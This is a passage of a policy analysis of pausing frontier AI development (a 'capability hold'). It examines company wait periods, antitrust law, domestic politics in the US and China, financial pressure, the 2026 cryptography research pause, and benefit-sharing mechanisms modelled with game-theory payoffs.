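The companies gave something up by delaying, so these delays are better evidence than an open letter. But the delays are short, and each company chose its own terms. OpenAI was responding to a specific failure, as any manufacturer might. Neither company has agreed to stay below a set level of capability, so neither is keeping a capability hold.

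After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. This wait shows how far a company will go alone. Amodei proposed a legal minimum more than four times as long, though he says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that a two-week wait for each of six generations of models would add 84 days in total. He assumes that no progress happens during the wait, but the real delay would probably be shorter because older models can continue the research. If a new model doubled the speed of research, two weeks with the old one would accomplish as much as one week with the new one. Each wait would then delay progress by one week, or six weeks over six generations. With 90-day waits,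 the total delay would be about nine months.

Häggström argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei responds that even a limited wait stops a new model from going straight to work on the next one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) questions the deeper assumption that Anthropic has to stay in front to improve the industry. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without leading, though with less influence, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

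A company that believes it must race can still try to change the circumstances that push it to. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares (So8res) is unsure whether the chance of building superintelligence more safely than others makes it moral to build it. But he thinks a company that makes this argument has an even greater duty to do everything in its power to end the race. By that standard, Amodei's calls for legislation matter at least as much as the 14 days.

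### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Companies that can't afford to stop alone could agree to stop together, but in the United States that agreement may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat some kinds as illegal whatever the justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement not to develop or release products.

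Safety may not be a defense even if a court weighs the benefits. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case in which engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that such bidding would endanger the public. The court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." He thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

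The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each lab decides for itself to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. In one intermediate design, each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one lab's failed test would still restrict another's output. A formal pact carries the most risk. Inspections, duties to notify one another and penalties for cheating would make a pause more stable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

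Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, refused. Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

A lawsuit followed within days. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18 for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Their complaint contains no leaked documents, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

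The case may well fail, because the companies' clearest shared commitment is to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit what they produce. But the case could still discourage a real pause, because companies that want to reassure one another have to say publicly what they will do, and plaintiffs can use those statements as evidence.

Some critics think the companies are exaggerating the legal problem. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Antitrust law isn't the only obstacle to a pause, since it has never stopped a company from pausing alone. A broad exemption could also let the largest developers agree on prices or keep out smaller rivals in the name of safety.

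An antitrust waiver from Washington would also leave the companies open to legal action in other jurisdictions. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that among standards agreed by competitors, it partially protects only those on sustainability.

Felstead suggests that US regulators issue guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept. This would help but wouldn't bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. A federal law requiring developers to stop at specified capability levels would largely remove the problem, since companies obeying a law aren't conspiring. It would also apply to companies that refused to join a voluntary pause. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

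## Political pressure to resume

A law could make every American AI company stop at once, but politicians would have to keep supporting it for as long as the hold lasted. Voters, investors, companies and government officials would all influence that support.

### Two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a leader who negotiates at two tables at once, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers. The leader may lose the deal if the foreign leaders are dissatisfied, and may lose office if the domestic groups are.

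Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then each side's constituents accept or reject it. Putnam calls the second step ratification. The term covers formal votes and also acceptance by any group whose cooperation the agreement needs. A country's "win-set" is the range of agreements its constituents would accept, and a deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

Suppose American constituents would accept a pause of up to 18 months, while Chinese constituents think anything under 12 months isn't worth letting in inspectors. Both would accept any length from 12 to 18 months. If a fall in share prices then cuts the American limit to nine months, no length is acceptable to both, even though neither government has changed its mind about AI or about the other government.

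Putnam also separates voluntary from involuntary defection. A government defects voluntarily when it cheats for its own gain, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and involuntarily when it wants to keep its promise but can't get its constituents to approve it. Inspections and penalties mainly deter voluntary defection.

The second kind of defection can be enough to end a hold. In the modified version of Gan's example, a country should hold only if it is at least 67 percent confident that its rival will. If it sees a 90 percent chance that the rival's government wants to comply, and a 70 percent chance that such a government can withstand the pressure at home, its confidence is 63 percent, so it should race. A government may also pretend that it cannot resist pressure at home, so the rival may never learn which kind of defection it faced.

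The risk that a government gives in to domestic pressure grows the longer a hold lasts. If two governments each have a 90 percent chance per year of withstanding that pressure, the chance that both do so for five years is about 35 percent. Any five-year hold would run through at least one American presidential election. A formal treaty would be harder for the next president to abandon, but 34 of the 100 senators could block it.

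### Who pays, and who can act first

The main benefit of a hold is a lower chance of catastrophe. Everyone shares that benefit but nobody can observe it, while the financial costs fall on fewer people, who can see them in their accounts.

| Group | What a hold would change | How soon it can react |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and lenders | Lower expected growth | The same day |
| AI companies | No sales from better models, less fear of rivals | Days or weeks |
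| Chipmakers and data center builders | Fewer new orders | Weeks or months |
| Security agencies | Fewer new tools, fewer new threats | Weeks |
| Legislators | Blame for a slump or for a disaster | Months or years |
| Voters | A small reduction in a shared risk | The next election |

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group often defeats a much larger one when each of its members has more at stake. Suppose a hold is worth $100 to each of 260 million American adults and costs each of ten companies $2 billion. The country gains $26 billion and loses $20 billion. But few people would spend a week campaigning for $100, while a company could spend $50 million on lobbying and, if it won, gain far more than it spent.

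Timing matters too. Investors can sell on the day a government announces a hold, while voters who support it can't reward the government until the next election. If the hold works, those voters may never find out what it prevented.

### Washington's answer to the labs

On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei published his call to slow down, reporters asked President Trump about it. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that wouldn't happen.

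A day later he called the idea "a hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also reports his argument that no industry had ever asked for regulation that could bankrupt it.

House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, saying the United States would "lose our edge to China." In the same remarks, he said that companies didn't need the government's permission to slow down and should do so if they wanted to (NPR, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks told companies much the same.

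These two positions are hard to combine. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the frontier models with which the United States is racing China. If they all slowed down voluntarily, the country would lose as much of its lead as if a law had forced them to. Johnson's position makes sense if he objects to government control in general, or expects the companies not to slow down.

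The China argument also counts against stopping alone. Amodei's plan ended with an agreement that would include authoritarian states, and Johnson's remarks don't address a hold that China joined and inspectors verified.

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for immediate action. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But most members of Congress were about to leave Washington until after the November elections. The only AI measure Congress could plausibly have passed before then was a weak one about electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

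The White House chose voluntary measures that do not limit AI capability. Trump met AI executives in late September and said they had signed an accord under which the industry would largely police itself. On October 4 he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" whose first stated purpose is to keep America in the lead (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group has told AI labs to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

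### Whether public opinion matters

Most Americans would like AI to slow down. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

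These polls don't show how much people would give up for a hold. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still vote based on the price of groceries, or change their mind on hearing that China is catching up. A hold needs support that lasts for years despite such concerns.

Political scientists disagree about how much majorities influence American policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion surveys with the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. They found that the average citizen's views made almost no difference to the outcomes once they accounted for the views of wealthy people and organized interest groups.

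Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90 percent of the same proposals. On the rest, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and middle-income Americans 47 percent, a much smaller advantage. The comparison leaves out interest groups, which matter more here.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes are a rough test for AI, and they suggest that a majority can beat a rich industry when it votes on the question directly instead of through a legislature.

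But opponents of the data centers mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. It is easier to organize people around these local, immediate problems than around a catastrophe that may never happen. The votes may still help a future hold by accident. In Gan's model, growing computing power shortens the time to respond, so slowing construction slows that loss, unless companies build somewhere else.

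The September debate also suggests that concentrated interests don't always win. Several of the most powerful AI companies asked for a slowdown, and the president turned them down. He may not have believed them. Sacks accused the companies of wanting rules that would shut out newer rivals, and of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. Or the president may have been responding to other interests that wanted the opposite. Nvidia sells chips to every lab, so a slowdown that eases competition between labs could reduce its orders from all of them.

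### Share prices and debt

Investors price a company by the profits they expect for many years ahead, so a hold could cut the company's share price sharply without reducing this year's sales. In the simplest valuation formula, a share is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors demand and the growth rate they expect. If they demand 10 percent and expect 7 percent growth, the share is worth 33 times that profit. If a hold lowers expected growth to 5 percent, the share is worth 20 times that profit, or 40 percent less.

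Debt makes it harder for companies to wait out a hold. A company that borrowed $10 billion at 7 percent to build a data center owes $700 million a year in interest, whether or not anybody trains a new model there. It could still rent the building out to run existing models, so a hold wouldn't make the investment worthless. The pressure to resume is greatest for companies that borrowed on the assumption that each new model would bring in much more revenue than the last.

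AI financing is now large enough to worry regulators. The Bank of England warned in late November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread. The Bank also said that share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

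AI investment also supports the wider economy. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. Without the boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would probably have produced some growth elsewhere, so a hold wouldn't have eliminated the full 92 percent. A president facing an election might still be unwilling to risk the slowdown a hold could cause.

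Markets fell in the autumn of 2026 although no hold was in place. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the November 5 drop to worries about financing and returns, and to worries that the Democrats' midterm victory two days earlier might slow data center construction.

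That last worry shows how quickly a political change can turn into a financial cost. A government that announced a hold should expect markets to react within hours, and calls to reverse it soon after. But if a slump has already led lenders to stop funding new data centers, companies give up less by agreeing not to train larger models. The companies most likely to resist would be those that need an impressive new model to raise money.

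### Nineteen days in June

The administration that rejected a slowdown had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department did this through an export-control order on June 12, three days after Fable 5's release. Officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, according to Garekar, and used export controls because the United States has no law specifically on AI safety. Both models became available again on July 1.

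The episode shows that the US government can act against a leading company within days and without Congress. But it is weak evidence about a capability hold, because the order restricted the use of two finished models and didn't stop Anthropic from developing the next one.

The 19-day episode also cost Anthropic little compared with a real hold. At the rate the company was earning by the end of July, its entire revenue for 19 days would have been about $3.4 billion, and it could keep selling its older models. The government was also worried about a specific problem, a weak safeguard, which a company can fix so that officials can declare the matter closed. No similar fix would settle a general fear that the next model might be too capable.

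A longer ban on a single company would have been harder to sustain. Its competitors could have taken its customers, and the company could fairly have complained that it alone was restricted for a danger the whole industry shared.

### The pause in cryptography research

A closer parallel to a capability hold began in secret in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause that work. One fear was that China might steal the results.

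VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the labs complied. But two anonymous sources in a Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), say all three did, with Anthropic in a holding pattern since October and Google nearly at a standstill since November. Anthropic's (2026) joint statement with OpenAI, published on December 5, does not mention a pause. It says the companies have restricted access to their findings and are strengthening safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography.

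Pressure to resume appeared within weeks. One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, that would be nearly two-thirds of the lead. But Epoch AI estimated the lead in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, which would make the loss about a third. Neither estimate measures progress in cryptography, the only field in which Anthropic lost time.

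The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research instead. Anthropic and OpenAI cite a similar argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and add that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The government might also classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, so that they could no longer see it.

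So far these objections have not ended the restraint. As of December 7, the NSA was considering stricter rules, including security clearances for sensitive work and first access to any significant finding. Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions.

The pause has probably lasted this long because a powerful agency, the NSA, wanted it. The NSA breaks other countries' codes and protects American secrets, so it benefits directly when nobody else learns of a weakness. The research also brings in little revenue, and the danger is concrete enough for officials to explain in a sentence. A general capability hold would cost far more, and no American agency has a comparable interest in defending it.

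The cryptography pause can also end naturally, because the discoveries will be much less dangerous once most of the internet has moved to encryption standards that don't share the weaknesses. Those standards already exist, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to them by mid-2027. By contrast, nobody can say when alignment research will make superintelligence much less dangerous.

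Secrecy helped at first by keeping most domestic groups out of the decision. Putnam describes arms-for-hostages talks that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favored, but that collapsed as soon as they became public. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several AI models without announcing it. This approach lets a president promise voters that nothing will slow AI while his officials slow parts of it. It would work badly for a hold with China, because Beijing can't easily verify a restraint that is hidden from the American public.

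### The domestic table in China

Ratification doesn't require elections. Putnam's example is the Japanese military's role in approving the London naval treaty of 1930. Chinese leaders don't face a hostile vote over AI, but they rely on ministries, the armed forces, local governments and companies to carry out their decisions. Outsiders can see much less of the bargaining among them.

In official documents, China's leaders call for both speed and control. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. In the same speech, he called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" and for a concentrated effort to master advanced chips and basic software. In September 2026, he called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). That phrase doesn't commit China to slowing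 down, since a government can believe it has its AI under control while advancing as fast as it can.

China's industrial targets for AI concern its use, which limits their conflict with a hold. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 aim for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents in 2027 and more than 90 percent in 2030. Officials could probably meet much of these targets with existing models.

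An older target, that China should lead the world in AI by 2030, is harder to reconcile with a hold. The State Council set it in its 2017 plan for AI. A hold that froze every company at its current level would rule this out, and Chinese officials could attack it as the Japanese navy attacked its 60 percent ratio. A common ceiling would be easier for China to accept, because Chinese companies could keep advancing until they reached it. But it would also let China catch up, which is why some American politicians oppose a moratorium. The two countries' win-sets may therefore not overlap at all on this point.

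Chinese companies have mixed incentives. A pause at the frontier would give them time to catch up with American rivals, but those that train on American models' answers would lose a cheap way to improve. Each would also worry that one of its dozens of strong domestic rivals might cheat. American export controls add to the pressure against a deal. Washington tightened its limits on AI chips just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A Chinese official who argued for restraint that week would have had to explain why China should stop while the United States was still trying to hold it back.

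The two governments have so far agreed only on things that are easy to defend at home, such as the channel for AI incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page statement on the September summit gave few details, as Wu notes. In Shenzhen the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. The US Treasury secretary said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen, neither side has explained how this will work. These promises don't require any company in either country to give up a sale, so they provide little evidence of whether either government could persuade its own constituents to accept a real hold.

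### When a foreign deal helps at home

Domestic politics can also support an agreement. At a 1978 economic summit in Bonn, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise. Putnam found that a minority inside each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding and used the foreign pressure to win the argument. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, publicly posed as reluctant throughout. The governments kept nearly all their promises.

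Officials in Washington and Beijing who favor restraint could help each other in the same way. An American official who wants a hold has no good answer to Johnson's argument while China is advancing, but would have one if China had accepted the same limit and inspectors. A Chinese official who wants a hold could likewise point out that the United States had signed the agreement.

The politics also depend on which leader signs the agreement. According to a familiar theory, hawks can make peace more easily than doves, as when President Nixon, a lifelong anticommunist, went to China. *The Ratification Premium* accepts the core of this theory but argues that dovish presidents can overcome their disadvantage by making deals with other elites. President Kennedy did something similar in 1963, when he met the Joint Chiefs' conditions for supporting the test ban.

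By this reasoning, Trump might persuade Congress to accept a hold more easily than a more cautious president could, since few people would suspect him of being soft on China or too fearful of AI. But he has told his supporters that the danger is a hoax, so he would have to give them a reason to accept the burden of guarding against it.

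## Sharing benefits and paying parties to stay in

A leader would find a hold easier to defend at home if they could point to a benefit from it. Governments and companies could pay a reluctant party for complying, make each party put up a deposit that it loses if it cheats, or promise everyone a share of what advanced AI eventually earns.

| Instrument | Payoffs it changes |
|---|---|
| Payment for compliance | Raises C for the recipient and lowers it for the payer |
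| Deposit forfeited on breach | Lowers T, and R too if both parties lose their deposits |
| Promised share of the winner's gains | Lowers T and raises S |

### When a payment helps

In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both hold and 3.2 if it alone advances, so each gains 0.7 by breaking the hold. Suppose the leader pays the follower 0.7 as long as both hold. The follower now gets 3.2 either way and has no reason to cheat. But the leader now gets only 1.8 from holding, so the payment has shifted the temptation to the leader, which would gain 1.4 by cheating.

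Without inspections, a payment can keep both countries in only if their payoffs from mutual cooperation (C) add up to at least as much as the payoffs each would get by defecting while the other cooperates (T). In Gan's example, the C payoffs add up to 5.0 and the T payoffs to 6.4, so no payment works.

Now suppose the leader is more afraid of losing control of its AI. It gets 3.6 if both parties hold and 3.2 if it alone advances. The follower gets 2.7 if both hold and 3.0 if it alone advances, so it would cheat without a payment. The two payoffs from holding add up to 6.3, and the two from cheating add up to 6.2, so a payment can keep both parties in. The follower needs 0.3 to stay, and the leader can pay up to 0.4 before it would rather cheat.

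That range assumes that cheating ends the payment, but a follower that cheats in secret keeps collecting until it is caught. If it then loses nothing but the payment, even a payment of 0.4 deters cheating only when the chance of getting caught is at least 75 percent.

Payments can help more when inspections already provide most of the deterrence. In Gan's model, if the leader expects a race to give it 55 percent of control instead of half, the follower gains less from the hold, and cooperation can be sustained only until month 10.8. By Gan's formulas, a payment of 0.2 from the leader would extend cooperation to about month 19, the same as when the two expected equal shares.

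Two countries can raise their combined payoff by exchanging goods that are worth more to the recipient than the provider gives up to supply them. Cash doesn't do this, because the recipient gains only what the payer loses. If each country gave up 0.1 to provide the other with something worth 0.8, each would get 3.2 from holding, and neither would gain by cheating. Access to AI models may be such a good, since giving another country access to a finished model costs little more than running it.

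### Deposits

Each party can leave a deposit with a third party and get it back if it complies, so neither has to pay the other. If p is the chance that a cheater gets caught, the deposit has to be at least 0.7 / p. It can be smaller if the rival also restarts after catching the cheater, because the cheater's payoff then also drops from 3.2 to 1.0.

| Chance of getting caught | Deposit needed if the rival doesn't respond | Deposit needed if the rival restarts |
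|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9 | none |
| 50% | 1.4 | none |
| 32% | 2.2 | none |
| 20% | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Deposits are most useful in the middle of this range. The parties don't need them when detection is good and a rival is ready to restart, and when detection is very poor, the deposit has to be implausibly large. Gan assigns survival and full strategic control a combined value of only 5, so no country could put up a deposit of 7.

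False alarms make a deposit more expensive. If inspectors catch 80 percent of cheaters but also wrongly accuse 20 percent of honest parties, the deposit has to be 0.7 / (0.8 − 0.2), or about 1.2. An honest party then loses 0.23 on average, which is still far better than a race. But the forfeited deposit shouldn't go to the rival, because the rival would then profit from making accusations.

Plan A contains something close to a deposit. If the deal breaks down, the two sides destroy the computing power built since it began. To make this possible, either each side holds kill switches for the other's data centers, or they build the data centers in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Chips have an advantage over money as a deposit because losing them also slows the cheater down. As the parties add computing power, a breakout becomes faster, but the deposit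 also grows.

If one side flips its switch, the other will probably do the same. *AI 2040*, the critique of Plan A, suggests that the plan could amount to a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis. The parties could reduce this problem by dividing the deposit into many small pieces and forfeiting one piece for a minor breach.

### Why sharing the prize weakens the race

In Gan's example, a country that advances alone and wins gets all the strategic control, worth 4. Suppose it has promised a share s of that value to the loser. With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the payoffs become:

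- T = 3.2 − 3.2s
- S = 0.6 + 3.2s

C and R don't change, because the two countries already share control equally in both cases. Once s passes 12.5 percent, a country would rather hold alone than race. When s reaches about 22 percent, T falls to 2.5 and cheating is no better than complying. From there on, holding is at least as good as advancing whatever the rival does, even without inspections. A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain in Roussel and colleagues' model for the same reason.

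Companies may also respond to sharing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize that makes up half the industry's value. In the model, each lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. That chance falls to 12 percent if speed no longer affects who wins the prize, and to 6 percent if a common rule also makes the labs account for the danger they impose on each other.

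The contest seems to explain 91 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule, but this share depends on the order of the steps and falls to 39 percent if the labs first take full account of the danger from their own research. Gan also chose the labs' sensitivity to speed so that the model would reproduce a fast race.

Sharing part of the prize has a smaller effect. If the labs agreed to split half of it equally no matter who won, Gan's formula would give the same result as for a contest half as sensitive to speed. Research would fall from 50 to 8 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Sharing half the prize would help a great deal, but it wouldn't replace a limit on capability.

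### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for sharing the prize began as an answer to inequality. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The rates would rise with a company's profits as a share of world output:

| Profits as a share of world output | Donation from profits in that range |
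|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would donate about $488 billion, just under 10 percent of its profits. It would have to earn about 11 percent of world output to give away 22 percent of its profits. Anthropic's revenue in July 2026 was running at about 0.06 percent of world GDP, so it would have owed nothing even if all of that had been profit.

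The low rates at the start were deliberate. A company in 2019 had only a tiny chance of earning so much, so the promise would have been cheap to make. O'Keefe and colleagues compared it to stock options, which are worth little when a company grants them but can later be worth billions. By 2026 the leading labs had much better prospects, so the same promise would cost them more.

The clause might also make a race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. If the more capable of two bitter enemies leads by 0.3 on the capability scale and both have full information, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If both promise to donate half the prize to causes they value at 60 percent of their own victory, losing is no longer as bad as a disaster. The follower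 then takes fewer risks, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.48.

Both companies benefit. The leader keeps only half the prize but is much more likely to survive, so its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.38. The follower's rises from 0 to 0.14. Bova and colleagues also find that companies have more reason to join when the competition is more dangerous. They propose that the clause take effect only after every competitor has signed, so that no company has to give away profits alone.

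### What current proposals offer

Proposals for countries include a wider range of benefits. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three kinds: the resources used to build AI, such as chips and training methods; access to finished systems; and money, such as a share of AI companies' profits or taxes. A frontier state could offer any of these on condition that the recipient follows safety rules or gives up its own risky project.

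Most offers have gone to countries that aren't competing at the frontier. The United States pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries, and China has promised poorer countries infrastructure and access to its products. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing with a rival would be harder for political and security reasons. But it could also be worth more. In January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China from their services, so an offer to let China use the best models under the hold would be a real concession.

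The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined, and would use sanctions if those incentives failed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for an international organization that would certify that countries met common standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so countries that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers.

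*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle powers form a partnership to build frontier AI. It argues that they can't catch up separately because American companies control about 75 percent of AI computing power. If a hold gave these countries nothing, they might pursue such a project and keep advancing outside the hold.

A more ambitious idea is for the U.S. and China to build AI together. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging two leading labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and having both governments direct their AI investment to the merged lab. The lab would develop one base model and adapt a version for each country. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country gains little from a model it can't run.

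It would be very hard to persuade Washington to accept that last term. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so an equal split would require it to give up about 43 percent of what it has. A joint lab would keep advancing AI capability, so it isn't a hold. Goldstein and Salib think both countries would lose too much by giving up advanced AI. A hold could, however, allow a joint lab to be the only place where capability increased.

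Rivals could also own parts of each other. Suppose two labs face Gan's payoffs and each owns a share k of the other. If one lab advances alone, its business earns 3.2 and its rival's earns 0.6, and the lab receives part of each in proportion to its holdings. It therefore no longer gains from breaking the hold once k reaches 27 percent. Competition authorities would probably object, because cross-ownership also weakens competition in prices and products.

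So far, governments seem more interested in owning stakes in their own AI companies than in each other's. Washington and Beijing were both reportedly considering stakes in their national AI champions in June 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*). A government that owns part of its leading lab earns more when that lab wins, which could strengthen its reasons to race, whereas a stake in the other country's lab would weaken them.

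### Why a winner might not share

A promise to share benefits must still bind the winner after it has won. The political scientist James Fearon described the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states may fight even when there is a bargain both would prefer, because a state that expects to become stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that bargaining can break down when large shifts in power happen quickly.

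Suppose two countries divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90 percent of this year's. From next year, the leader will have decisive power and the follower can secure only 0.1 a year. Racing now would destroy some of the value, leaving the follower with an expected 0.3 a year and the leader with 0.4. Both would prefer a permanent deal that gave the follower 0.35 and the leader 0.65 to racing.

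The follower has no reason to trust that deal, since it couldn't make the leader pay after this year. Even if the leader handed over everything this year, the follower would get 1 now and 0.1 a year afterward, which is worth 1.9 today, while racing is worth 3.0. So they race, and both end up worse off than under the deal.

Gan points out that such a shift is harder to see during an AI pause, when computing power grows but the gap between the two countries' systems doesn't change.

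The earlier finding that a 22 percent share removes the temptation to cheat therefore has a serious weakness, because T falls only if the country that breaks the hold expects to hand over that share. A country willing to break its promise not to advance may well break its promise to share the proceeds. If the loser sees only an even chance that the winner will pay, holding alone is worth 0.95 to it, so it would rather race, which is worth 1.0.

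Companies' promises to share benefits may be easier to enforce than states' promises, because courts can make an ordinary company pay. Courts can do this only while the state is stronger than the company, and Bova and colleagues note that the winner of an AI race might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings. For states, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists benefit-sharing only as a "soft" commitment, on the grounds that hard commitments are probably technically infeasible.

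A winner might still share voluntarily. If AI made it enormously rich, it could share a small part of its wealth while giving up almost nothing it cared about. It might also want to keep its reputation, which Finke thinks would be especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI kept gaining from trade with each other. He considers that uncertain. A country facing permanent subordination would take a great risk by relying on the winner to share.

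### Making the promise harder to break

Paying in advance removes the need to trust the winner, but the payment has to be large. In the example above, the follower would need at least 2.1 now, more than two years' worth of everything the two countries divide. The leader would have to hand over lasting assets that it couldn't take back, such as chips on the follower's territory or technology for defending against attack, rather than money in an American bank.

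Third parties can hold assets for both sides. This should deter an ordinary breach, after which the cheater is richer or somewhat stronger but still needs banks, trading partners and allies. It will not deter a state that can take the assets by force or no longer needs them.

Shared control of computing power has the best chance of working because it can stop a party before it gains a decisive advantage. If each country holds keys to the other's chips, the loser doesn't have to rely on the winner's generosity. Goldstein and Salib argue similarly for the joint lab they propose. They reject a simple promise to exchange models because either country could secretly develop a better one and share an inferior version. Their lab avoids this problem only if it stays ahead of every secret project, so it would still need inspectors.

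All three answers reduce the leader's relative power, whereas sharing cash or medical technology might not. If the leader offers only what it can withdraw at any time, it can punish cheating, but the recipient gets little protection. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that comes to depend on shared AI could be more vulnerable than before if the provider cut it off.

### Paying with technology

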